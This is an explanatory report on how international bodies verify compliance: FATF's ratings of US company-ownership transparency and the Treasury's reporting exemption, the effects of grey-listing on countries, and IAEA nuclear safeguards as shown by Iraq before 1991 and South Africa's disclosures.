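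A company had to name anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it, and supply each person's date of birth, address and identity document. It had 30 days to report any change. A person who wilfully gave false information or failed to report risked a civil penalty of up to 500 dollars a day, a criminal fine of up to 10,000 dollars and up to two years in prison. The public could not see the register, but police, some regulators, foreign authorities and banks could request access under certain conditions. The Act exempted 23 kinds of entity, mostly ones that other regulators already supervised.

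In March 2024, less than three months after reporting began, FATF raised the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24. The United States then satisfied 32 of the 40 Recommendations, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024). Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, credited the new rating to a decade of work, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra.

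The full review, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), shows how a body assesses law on paper. An analyst from the Canadian federal police did the assessment with support from FATF's secretariat, and FATF's members adopted it in writing, without a meeting. It covers the 15 criteria of the older version of the Recommendation. The United States met six and mostly met eight, and the remaining one did not apply because American states ban bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate.

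The reviewers relied on the new register and on a rule, in force since 2018, that required banks to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts. These gave investigators two independent sources, which FinCEN could compare to find discrepancies.

The reviewers had little evidence about accuracy beyond the text of the law. Each company had to certify that its report was true and faced penalties for lying, which the reviewers concluded "should ensure" that the information was as accurate as possible. This is a prediction about how companies will behave, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it. It was also too early to check, because existing companies had until January 2025 to file. The reviewers' report states that it does not address effectiveness. Because FATF updated legal ratings between evaluations, the United States could get a better legal rating for the register before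 most companies had to be in it.

### The Treasury exempts American companies

In late 2024 and early 2025, federal judges in two cases issued nationwide orders that disrupted the duty to report to the register. The Supreme Court suspended one order in January 2025, and the judge in the other case suspended his own on 18 February, which brought the duty back into force.

It lasted less than two weeks. On 2 March the Treasury, now under the second Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce penalties against American companies or citizens. Later that month FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted them from reporting. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

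The Treasury's case was mainly about cost. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the reporting requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and said the government could remove it "without compromising our national security". FinCEN also cited privacy and information security as reasons for deleting what American owners had already reported.

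A register of this kind makes honest small-business owners file a form, and a determined criminal can lie on it. A database of names, addresses and identity documents would also be valuable to thieves. But when FinCEN wrote the original rule in 2022, it estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report, and most small companies have simple structures. The government could also have exempted small trading businesses with staff and premises, or made the form easier, while still covering shell companies.

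Instead, the exemption covers more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO pointed out that the Treasury's own 2026 assessment of laundering risks describes launderers using shell companies to move the proceeds of drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. Many states collect the names of a company's officers or managers, but those people may not be the owners. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to deal with this gap. The Treasury disagreed, and the recommendation remains open.

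Only foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must now report their owners, and they need to name only the foreign ones. A foreign company with only American owners must still file a report, but without naming them. Every company formed in the United States is exempt, whoever owns it, so a foreign criminal can stay off the register by forming a company in Delaware or Wyoming instead of registering a foreign one.

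The second mechanism has also become somewhat weaker. Banks must still identify a company's owners when it first opens an account. But in February 2026 FinCEN allowed them to stop repeating the check for each further account, unless they learn something that casts doubt on the information they have or their own risk procedures require it. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had also hoped to use the register to check what customers told them, but that the exemption prevents them from doing so for American companies.

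FinCEN also plans to delete the reports, about 15 million, that it received from American companies before the exemption. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), they argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the reports would break federal record-keeping rules. If they win, American companies may have to report again.

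Congress has not repealed the Act, and a reviewer who read only the statute would find the duty to report, the definition of an owner and the penalties much as they were in 2024. The government instead changed the regulation that decides who must report, and a government can change a regulation much faster than a law. FATF gave the United States its better rating in March 2024, and within a year the Treasury had stopped enforcing the duty against American companies.

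### The 2026 evaluation

FATF and its regional bodies for the Asia-Pacific and the Caribbean jointly assessed the United States. The assessors visited in March 2026, a year after the exemption began, and FATF (2026) published the evaluation on 1 December. Pycraft (2026) quotes its findings at length in *FATF US evaluation 2026*. He writes about offshore finance and has criticised the exemption, but the ratings he reports are FATF's.

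| | 2016 evaluation | 2024 legal review | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 24 (company ownership) | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
| Effectiveness on ownership transparency | Low | Not assessed | Low |
| Recommendations satisfied (of 40) | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial (of 11) | 8 | Not assessed | 9 |

The assessors found that the American ownership rules leave out domestic companies and American owners, and that nobody checks the information foreign companies submit. They compared the estimated 11,667 foreign companies reporting each year with the 32 million companies the original rule would have covered. They concluded that the United States had not shown that such a narrow scope matched the risks.

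The fall from largely to partially compliant probably has two causes. The Treasury's exemption removed most of what the 2024 reviewers had given credit for. The evaluation also came after FATF had tightened Recommendation 24, so the rating might have fallen even without the exemption. Effectiveness was rated low because the register never had time to produce results. The duty to report applied to American companies for only a little over a year, and courts suspended it for part of that time.

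Like FATF, the OECD has objected. In June 2026 its review of tax transparency found the United States only partially compliant on the availability of ownership information (Pinner, 2026, *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency*). Its concerns included how American tax filings define a beneficial owner.

### Results without the laws

Apart from ownership, the United States does worse on Recommendations than on outcomes, the opposite of most countries. It now satisfies 75 percent of Recommendations and 82 percent of outcomes, against 85 and 43 percent for FATF's members in the 2022 stocktake. All nine countries in the previous section's table, even Belgium, satisfied more Recommendations than the United States, but only Latvia did better on outcomes.

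The exemption did not create this pattern, since the figures were almost the same in 2016. Most of the outcomes depend on what government agencies do, and American agencies are large, experienced and well funded. In 2016 FATF credited them with more than 1,200 money laundering convictions a year and with confiscating over 4.4 billion dollars in 2014. The missing laws mostly concern private businesses. The United States has never held lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation firms to all the rules that banks follow, and these professions have a lot of influence over legislation.

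The way FATF counts also makes the difference look larger. In the 2024 ratings, the United States was non-compliant on three Recommendations, all concerning businesses outside finance. Only one outcome covers those businesses, so the same political choice can lead a country to fail three Recommendations but only one outcome. In 2026 the United States failed on only that outcome and ownership transparency, and it was rated low on both.

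The United States is good at pursuing money launderers even though it often does not know who owns its companies. One explanation is that its investigators have other ways to identify owners. Through FinCEN, for example, they can ask more than 22,000 financial institutions whether a suspect holds an account. The assessors accepted that American authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but found that scattered information and slow access kept the authorities from looking systematically for the companies behind fraud, drug trafficking and sanctions evasion.

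This limits what we can conclude from the nine good ratings. Assessors can examine the cases that investigators brought, but they can learn much less about a company that nobody investigated because its owner's name was not on any list. The ratings also don't measure the effect on other countries. A prosecutor in Nigeria or Brazil who traces stolen money to an American company doesn't have the FBI's resources and may have to drop the case without a register.

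A low legal score can understate what a government achieves, but that does not make the laws optional for a country with good police. The United States received a low rating on ownership in both evaluations, ten years apart, and the strength of its agencies in other areas has not made up for that.

The government and its critics have emphasised different parts of the same report. On 6 November, after FATF's members had adopted the evaluation but before it was published, the Treasury announced in a press release headline that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. A government receives two sets of ratings and can choose which one to announce. The Treasury's headline is a fair description of nine of the 11 outcomes, and FATF's summary calls the system "mature and highly capable". But the summary also describes "longstanding gaps" on ownership and on the regulation of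 lawyers and similar professions, which create "material deficiencies". Two days after the report was published, the trade publication Compliance Week ran a story titled *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026).

FATF has put the United States under enhanced follow-up, the stricter of its two tracks for monitoring countries after an evaluation. This is separate from the grey list. FATF's roadmap gives the government three years to make ownership information on American companies available to federal authorities and to end the exemption for American owners of foreign companies. To do this, the government would have to reverse a rule that the Treasury made permanent less than four months before the evaluation report came out.

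## The grey list: what financial pressure on countries achieves

Enhanced follow-up, where the United States now stands, mostly requires a country to tell FATF's other members what it has fixed, more often than it would on the regular track. Few people outside the field hear about it. The grey list, by contrast, is a public warning, which FATF publishes every February, June and October under the title *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*. A country on it has promised to fix its main weaknesses by agreed dates. FATF also has a black list for countries that do not cooperate, but it has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

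### Getting on and off the list

A bad enough evaluation makes a country eligible for listing. In the fourth round, either 20 failing grades on the 40 Recommendations or low ratings on six of the 11 outcomes was enough. The country then normally had a year to improve. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes this stage as a negotiation with FATF's staff, which can end in a public listing if the country makes too little progress.

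A listed country works through an action plan, a set of numbered items based on the worst findings of its evaluation. Experts from other countries review its progress, usually three times a year. Once FATF's members decide that the country has substantially completed the plan, they send a team to the country to check. If the visit goes well, they can remove the country from the list at their next meeting.

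South Africa received failing ratings on all 11 outcomes in its 2021 evaluation. Parliament passed two amending laws in December 2022, but FATF still listed the country in February 2023, with a 22-item plan. Most of the plan concerned how officials used their powers.

| Subject | What the law provided | What South Africa had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Company ownership | Companies must file the names of their beneficial owners | Authorities get accurate information in time and penalise companies that break the rules |
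| Supervision | More kinds of business come under the anti-money-laundering law | Supervisors inspect by risk and impose penalties that deter |
| Money laundering | The offence had existed since the 1990s | A sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of serious and complex cases |

The work on prosecutions took longest. South Africa's National Treasury (2025) reported that by February 2025 the country had addressed or largely addressed 20 of the 22 items, and that the remaining two required it to investigate and prosecute more cases of complex money laundering and terrorist financing. The Citizen's *SA nears Financial Action Task Force greylist exit, on-site visit next step* (2025) reported that in June FATF accepted that South Africa had sustained an increase in these investigations and prosecutions, and approved an on-site visit.

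When the reviewers visited on 29 and 30 July, they had to confirm that the reforms had begun and were continuing, and that the government was still committed to them. They met officials and representatives of banks and other regulated businesses, and according to the Treasury, two deputy ministers assured them of the government's political commitment. A standard evaluation visit lasts about ten working days, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. Two days of meetings can show that a new unit exists and has cases, but they cannot replace a new set of ratings.

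FATF removed South Africa from the grey list on 24 October 2025, 32 months after listing it. To complete its action plan, the country had to bring more cases as well as pass laws. However, FATF measured the increase against South Africa's own weak record, so the country could complete the plan and still prosecute only a small share of its money launderers. Its next full evaluation, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) dates to 2026–27, will be a better test of enforcement.

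### Why banks impose most of the cost

FATF does not tell banks to treat customers from grey-listed countries differently. In June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2026) reminded firms that FATF does not call for extra checks on those countries, but in the same sentence encouraged firms to take those countries' risks into account.

Banks have their own reasons to do so. National laws require them to check riskier customers more closely, and regulators fine banks that fail to. The political scientist Julia Morse, who presented her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* at the UCLA Burkle Center, gives the example of Standard Chartered, which paid 1.1 billion dollars over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Experts disagree about how to measure a country's risk, so a clear list from a respected body is useful to compliance departments. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that many banks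 update their automated risk systems only when FATF publishes its list. The extra checks delay payments and make them more expensive. A bank that earns little in a small country may find it cheaper to leave.

Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement". FATF's members avoid the diplomatic damage of openly punishing another government. The listed government also has nobody to lobby, since FATF never ordered the banks to do anything. Instead, pressure builds within the country, as it did in the Philippines, where many families depend on money sent from abroad. The remittance industry there pushed for stricter rules on itself because it wanted the country off the list.

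### How much money leaves

Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the cost in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, using quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main sample had 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, and 28 of these had been on the list.

The troubles that get a country listed may also drive investors away, so a simple comparison before and after listing would mislead. The researchers therefore started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used lasso, a machine-learning method that discards variables with little predictive value, once to find variables that predict capital flows and once to find those that predict listing. They then controlled for every variable that either step selected.

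Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP on average around the time of listing, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment, and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for roughly a third of the fall. This estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the fall is 4.8 percent. Listing is also rare in the data, at about 0.7 percent of observations, and the method can control only for measured factors.

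Lagarda and Verastegui used more recent data from 86 countries, 45 of which had been listed at some point. Their method was similar, and they also looked for a sudden break in the flows at the date of publication. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is smaller partly because they tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. The fall was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot. After countries left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows came back, perhaps because a bank that has closed its channels to a country has to pay to rebuild them.

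Other restrictions can outlast the listing too. FATF listed Monaco in June 2024 and removed it on 30 October 2026, after two years of reforms and an increase in asset seizures. Two weeks later the European Union's own restrictions were still in place, Tanti (2026) reported in *Monaco celebrates FATF grey list exit, but EU restrictions remain. Why?*

Some researchers doubt that listing does financial harm on average. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell by around 15 percent, but gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in her sample. When other political scientists reran her model with all 47 countries listed in the period, the estimated fall was only about 2 percent and no longer statistically significant. They found no drop in foreign direct investment or development aid either. They argue that banks learn little from one list of countries because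 they consult dozens of lists and buy detailed information about individual clients. Governments may still reform because they expect listing to hurt. If so, the list works partly as a ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense, sustained by a shared but unchecked belief.

The 2026 study is the best evidence that listing harms countries, because it tests for a sudden change on the day a listing is published. Its results suggest moderate harm, well below the International Monetary Fund's headline figure, and mainly to open, developing economies.

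### New laws or better results?

The best-documented response to listing is the passage of new laws. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse looked at laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, just before FATF began the current list, about 20 percent of the countries it never listed had a strong law of this kind, while none of the countries it later listed did. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower to adopt one than many listed countries.

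*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) credits the grey list with a significant rise in the number of states that make terrorist financing a crime. The evidence is observational, and a country could hardly leave the list without passing such a law. But the listed countries started behind, so it is unlikely that they were simply keener on reform. Those with the most cross-border banking also moved fastest, as one would expect if they were acting out of fear of losing business.

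There is far less evidence about effects on crime itself. In her talk, Morse said that terrorist attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law, but that this may be because governments worried about terrorism do many things at once. There is no good data to compare for money laundering. Zerden notes that her book does not test whether the list reduces illicit finance, and Lagarda and Verastegui say the same of their results.

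Critics say that governments make cosmetic reforms to get off the list. *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot*, a 2024 opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner*, objected when FATF removed Türkiye in June 2024 after almost three years. It argued that the country had met FATF's technical demands without seriously fighting terrorist financing, and pointed to the government's support for Hamas. The dispute is partly about foreign policy, but FATF's own 2026 evaluation supports some of the criticism. Türkiye had nearly all the required laws but failed most of the outcomes, including the one on keeping funds from terrorists. A country can therefore complete its action plan and leave the list while failing most of the tests of effectiveness.

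FATF responds that it uses the plan and the visit to check for lasting changes in practice. South Africa's plan supports this, since the country could not have completed it by passing new laws alone. Countries also receive expert advice with their plans, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement is due to the threat and how much to the advice.

### Harm to poor customers and charities

When a bank pulls out of a country, it cuts off honest customers along with criminals. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more without competitors. For a time, no bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. The list is only one cause of these withdrawals, since new capital rules for banks also contributed. Families who live on remittances lose part of each payment to higher fees, and some people turn to informal channels that the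 police cannot monitor.

Charities that work in conflict zones have a related problem, because they send money to places that banks avoid. Some governments have also used FATF's standard on terrorist financing to justify restricting charities they dislike, and a government that fears listing can defend such restrictions as compliance.

FATF has acknowledged both kinds of harm. In 2023 it rewrote its Recommendation on non-profit organisations to make clear that governments should apply focused measures only to those at real risk of abuse. In 2025 it changed its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers, but neither change requires a bank to keep an account that loses money.

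### Who gets listed

More than half of the countries on the grey list in early 2025 were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). Afronomicslaw's *Grey-Listing, Global Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and the Classic Divide* criticises FATF for never listing Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, all leading suppliers of financial secrecy. IFC Review, citing Bloomberg, reported criticism that FATF was too tough on emerging markets and too lenient on powerful members such as the United States, Australia and Switzerland, which did not properly regulate lawyers and estate agents.

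Neither powerful allies nor FATF membership guarantees that a country will stay off the list. Morse counted at least 18 official American allies among the listed countries, and South Africa and Türkiye, which have both been listed, are FATF members. Much of the imbalance comes from the thresholds, which add up failing grades. A poor country with weak institutions everywhere will therefore reach them, while a rich country with one huge gap will not. On its 2026 ratings, the United States would have been far from the fourth-round thresholds, despite its anonymous companies.

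Powerful countries can also resist being listed. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list of high-risk places, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. Within hours, the US Treasury advised American banks to ignore it. Saudi Arabia threatened to cancel contracts, and the EU's member states rejected the list unanimously, as Morse recounted in Good Authority. A list enforced by banks needs the support of the largest financial centres, and the trade restrictions proposed for AI would similarly need the support of large economies.

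FATF changed its criteria in 2024 to meet some of these complaints. Under the rules in FATF (2024), announced in October, a country that reaches the thresholds has priority for review if it is a FATF member, has a high income or has a financial sector worth more than 10 billion dollars. High-income countries with two or fewer banks are exempt from the income test. FATF will review the least developed countries only if its members agree that they pose a significant risk, and may give them two years to improve before considering them for listing. It expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list during the current round.

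De Anda Madrazo, as FATF's president, told Bloomberg that the change was in how FATF treats countries with serious deficiencies. The change should spare many poor countries a punishment that did little for anyone else's security. But the new priority applies to a rich country only if it fails in many areas, so a rich country with an otherwise good record can keep one large gap without being listed.

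## Iraq before 1991: nuclear inspections limited to declared sites

Unlike FATF's assessors, nuclear inspectors can measure what they are checking, but in Iraq in the 1980s this was not enough to reveal a secret weapons programme. After checking the uranium that Iraq had declared, inspectors correctly reported that none of it was missing. Iraq was running the weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site.

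### What a state agrees to

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under the agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It must keep national accounts of that material, tell the agency how much it holds and where, report changes, describe the design of its plants, and admit inspectors.

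IAEA safeguards are meant to ensure "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, according to NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The standard goal is to detect such a loss within one month, or within three months if the state would first have to extract the material from spent fuel (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

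At an ordinary power reactor, inspectors mostly count fuel. It comes in large numbered assemblies, so they can compare the assemblies in the building with the operator's records and the state's reports. Between visits, cameras record the places where fuel could leave, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

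Inspectors can't count plutonium when a plant handles it as a liquid or a powder. They have to weigh it, sample it and measure it with radiation detectors, and every measurement has some error.

### How much plutonium can go missing unnoticed

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. The operator typically stops work once a year to measure the stock. Inspectors add the plutonium that came in during the year to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and the closing stock. The remainder is the "material unaccounted for", which would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nothing had been lost.

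Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. Even if nobody takes anything, the remainder will vary around zero with a standard error of 80 kg. The inspectors therefore need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. By convention they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. They also want a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss, and for that the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

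(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely higher than if it had taken nothing. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the usual confidence, the plant would have to cut its measurement uncertainty from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent.

The example is close to a real plant. Lyman reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same formula to Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho and got 246 kg, which implies a slightly smaller flow of plutonium than the example's. The plant was still under construction in 2026, according to the Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* (2026).

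More frequent measurement helps, but not enough. With a monthly balance and the same 1 percent error, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 22 kg or more, ignoring error in measuring the stock inside the plant. A state could take less than that each month and still have several bombs' worth by the end of the year.

Discrepancies also have innocent causes. By 1994, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium, much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator resisted the agency's request to cut the equipment open until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent 100 million dollars cleaning and replacing the equipment. At Britain's Thorp plant, a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accounting staff got the first sign of trouble, ahead of the safety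 instruments, which were partly broken. Lyman complains that the agency has let such discrepancies stand for years because it is reluctant to treat them as violations.

Inspectors therefore use other methods alongside the accounts. They compare the finished plant with its drawings to look for undeclared pipes, and they use cameras, seals and instruments to watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. A state that wanted to steal plutonium would have to get it past these checks as well as falsify the accounts. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concluded that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, but that it is hard to say how much confidence the other methods add. It doubted that conventional accounting could detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium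 a year at plants that process much more than 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes.

### What the inspectors saw in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. Its main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where it had reactors from France and the Soviet Union. Israel bombed the largest reactor in 1981, before it started up. The site still held highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel, roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors came about twice a year to check it.

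Iraq expanded its secret programme after the bombing. Its scientists worked on electromagnetic separation in other buildings at Tuwaitha. This method uses large magnets to separate uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, from the heavier uranium-238. The United States had used it during the Second World War and then largely abandoned it, so few foreign analysts expected to see it again. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second one elsewhere. It also worked on centrifuges and bomb design, and separated a few grams of plutonium in undeclared experiments.

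The inspectors had little chance of seeing any of this. On routine visits they could go only to agreed points inside declared facilities. The number of visits depended mainly on how much nuclear material a state had declared, so the agency spent much of its effort in countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan, West Germany and Canada. A state also did not have to tell the agency about a new plant until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it.

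Governments had wanted these limits, partly to protect their nuclear industries. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides critical of the agency, quotes the model agreement's requirements that safeguards avoid "hampering" a state's development and "undue interference" in its nuclear activities. The agency could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed grounds for suspicion and the state's consent. Before 1991 it had never used this power to look for a hidden plant. OTA found that the agency's member states had not given it the political support or the money for such searches. They had held its budget at zero real growth since 1985.

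### What came out after the war

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. The agency's teams began work in May with help from a new UN commission and foreign intelligence services. An Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic programme, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving large pieces of equipment. In late June inspectors caught up with a truck convoy near Fallujah and photographed parts of the separation magnets while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Samples from Tuwaitha also contained traces of enriched uranium that did not match Iraq's declarations.

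Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. In September inspectors seized documents on the design of the bomb and refused to hand them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

Intelligence services had missed most of the programme too. When the air war began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors eventually identified more than 20.

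The agency's earlier finding that Iraq had not diverted declared material was still true, and after the war inspectors accounted for the declared highly enriched uranium. Iraq's breach was that it had hidden other material and other plants. Counting the fuel at Tuwaitha, even every week, would not have told inspectors anything about Tarmiya. They had carried out their procedures properly, but the procedures could not show whether Iraq was building a bomb. This is close to what Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling.

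The routine inspections still had some value. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors visited in November 1990 and found the fuel in place, and the war stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any uranium from it. Before the crash programme, Iraq had spent years building its own enrichment plants, a slower and far more expensive route. The inspections were plausibly one reason it chose that route, although it also wanted more than one bomb.

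### South Africa opens its records

From 1991 the agency had the harder task of determining whether South Africa's declaration was complete. The government had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in July 1991. It then declared its stock of highly enriched uranium without at first explaining what the uranium had been for.

Inspectors used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and compared the result with the declared stock. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and the government let inspectors visit any site they asked to see. The inspectors interviewed staff, went through the former weapons buildings, checked the dismantling records and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

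Later that year the agency reported that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declared stock, given the usual uncertainties in such data. This was strong evidence but not proof. The plant had run for more than a decade, so small errors in its records could add up to a significant amount, and the government had destroyed many documents on the bombs' design. But the records, interviews and buildings all supported the same account, and South Africa had no obvious reason to give up its arsenal and then hide part of the uranium. In Iraq, inspectors got comparable access only after the country had lost a war and the Security Council had passed a resolution.

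### Looking for what a state has not declared

In 1993 the agency began a review of safeguards, named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years. The staff divided their ideas into measures the agency could take under existing agreements and measures that needed new legal powers.

The most important change under existing powers was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall or a machine, and a laboratory searches it for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, while uranium for weapons is usually around 90 percent. If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium above 5 percent, finding a few particles at 60 percent is evidence that the claim is false. Such particles are very hard to clean away completely. But they can also arrive on second-hand equipment, so inspectors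 have to find out where they came from before accusing anyone. Such samples had already helped to expose a false declaration by North Korea in 1992, which the next section covers.

The new legal powers came in the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and its factories for centrifuge parts and similar equipment, as well as its nuclear material. It must also report exports of such equipment. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next to the reactors.

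The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it does not let inspectors go anywhere at any time. A host can shield commercial secrets, for example, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. According to Lyman, the agency's director of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not ensure that inspectors would discover all undeclared activities. The basic difficulty, according to OTA, is that inspectors may be able to prove a violation but can never prove compliance beyond doubt.

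### What the agency now concludes about each state

For a state with both agreements, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. The table shows the agency's results for 2025, from the Japanese regulator's *Publication of the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025* (2026). The table leaves out North Korea, where the agency could not carry out inspections, and three treaty members that had no safeguards agreement.

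| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; the search for undeclared activity continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
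| Comprehensive agreement only | 1 (Iran) | Declared material at some sites remained in peaceful activities; no conclusion for sites damaged by military attack |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 11 | None |
| Voluntary agreements of the five nuclear-armed treaty members | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
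| Agreements covering particular materials or plants | 3 | The material and plants covered remained in peaceful use |

Iraq in the 1980s would have been one of the 32 states with a clean result for declared material. The agency reports that result separately from the broader conclusion, which shows readers how much it has checked, as FATF does with its two sets of grades.

The number of states with the broader conclusion is not growing quickly. The IAEA also drew it for 75 states in 2024. Some of the 63 states still without it have done nothing suspicious. For example, the EU (2026) told the agency's board that Ukraine had again not received it because conditions outside the country's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its nuclear material.

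The 11 states without any conclusion still use an old agreement that suspends most of the ordinary checks for countries with little or no nuclear material. The board changed the standard text more than 20 years ago, but the agency cannot impose the new version on a state that does nothing.

Once a state has the broader conclusion, the agency may inspect its declared plants less often, reasoning that a state without hidden plants would struggle to turn diverted material into a weapon quickly. Lyman objected to this because a few kilograms of plutonium would be enough for a terrorist group, and he wanted the agency to improve its accounting at declared plants as well. OTA ranked the search for hidden plants above small improvements at declared ones, but warned that weakening the ordinary checks too much would make diversion more attractive.

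### The argument about bias

The agency now plans its inspections for each state as a whole. Its staff work out the ways that state could get material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a hidden one. They estimate how long each would take and choose inspections that would detect it in time. Two countries with similar reactors can therefore get different inspections.

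Russia led the objections to this approach from about 2012, and several other governments shared its concerns. Under the old rules, a state could estimate from its declared material how many inspections to expect. The critics feared that officials would now use their own discretion, go easier on the friends of powerful countries, and rely on intelligence that a state's rivals had supplied and might have invented.

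In a long clarifying document in 2014, the IAEA replied that it plans inspections using objective, technical factors, such as the type of agreement a state has, its nuclear plants and skills, and how past inspections there have gone. It said that it makes no political judgements, pursues the same objectives in every state with the same kind of agreement, and tests information from other governments against its own findings. It also said that the approach gives inspectors no new legal rights. The agency still referred to the document in its 2025 report to members. The EU supports the approach.

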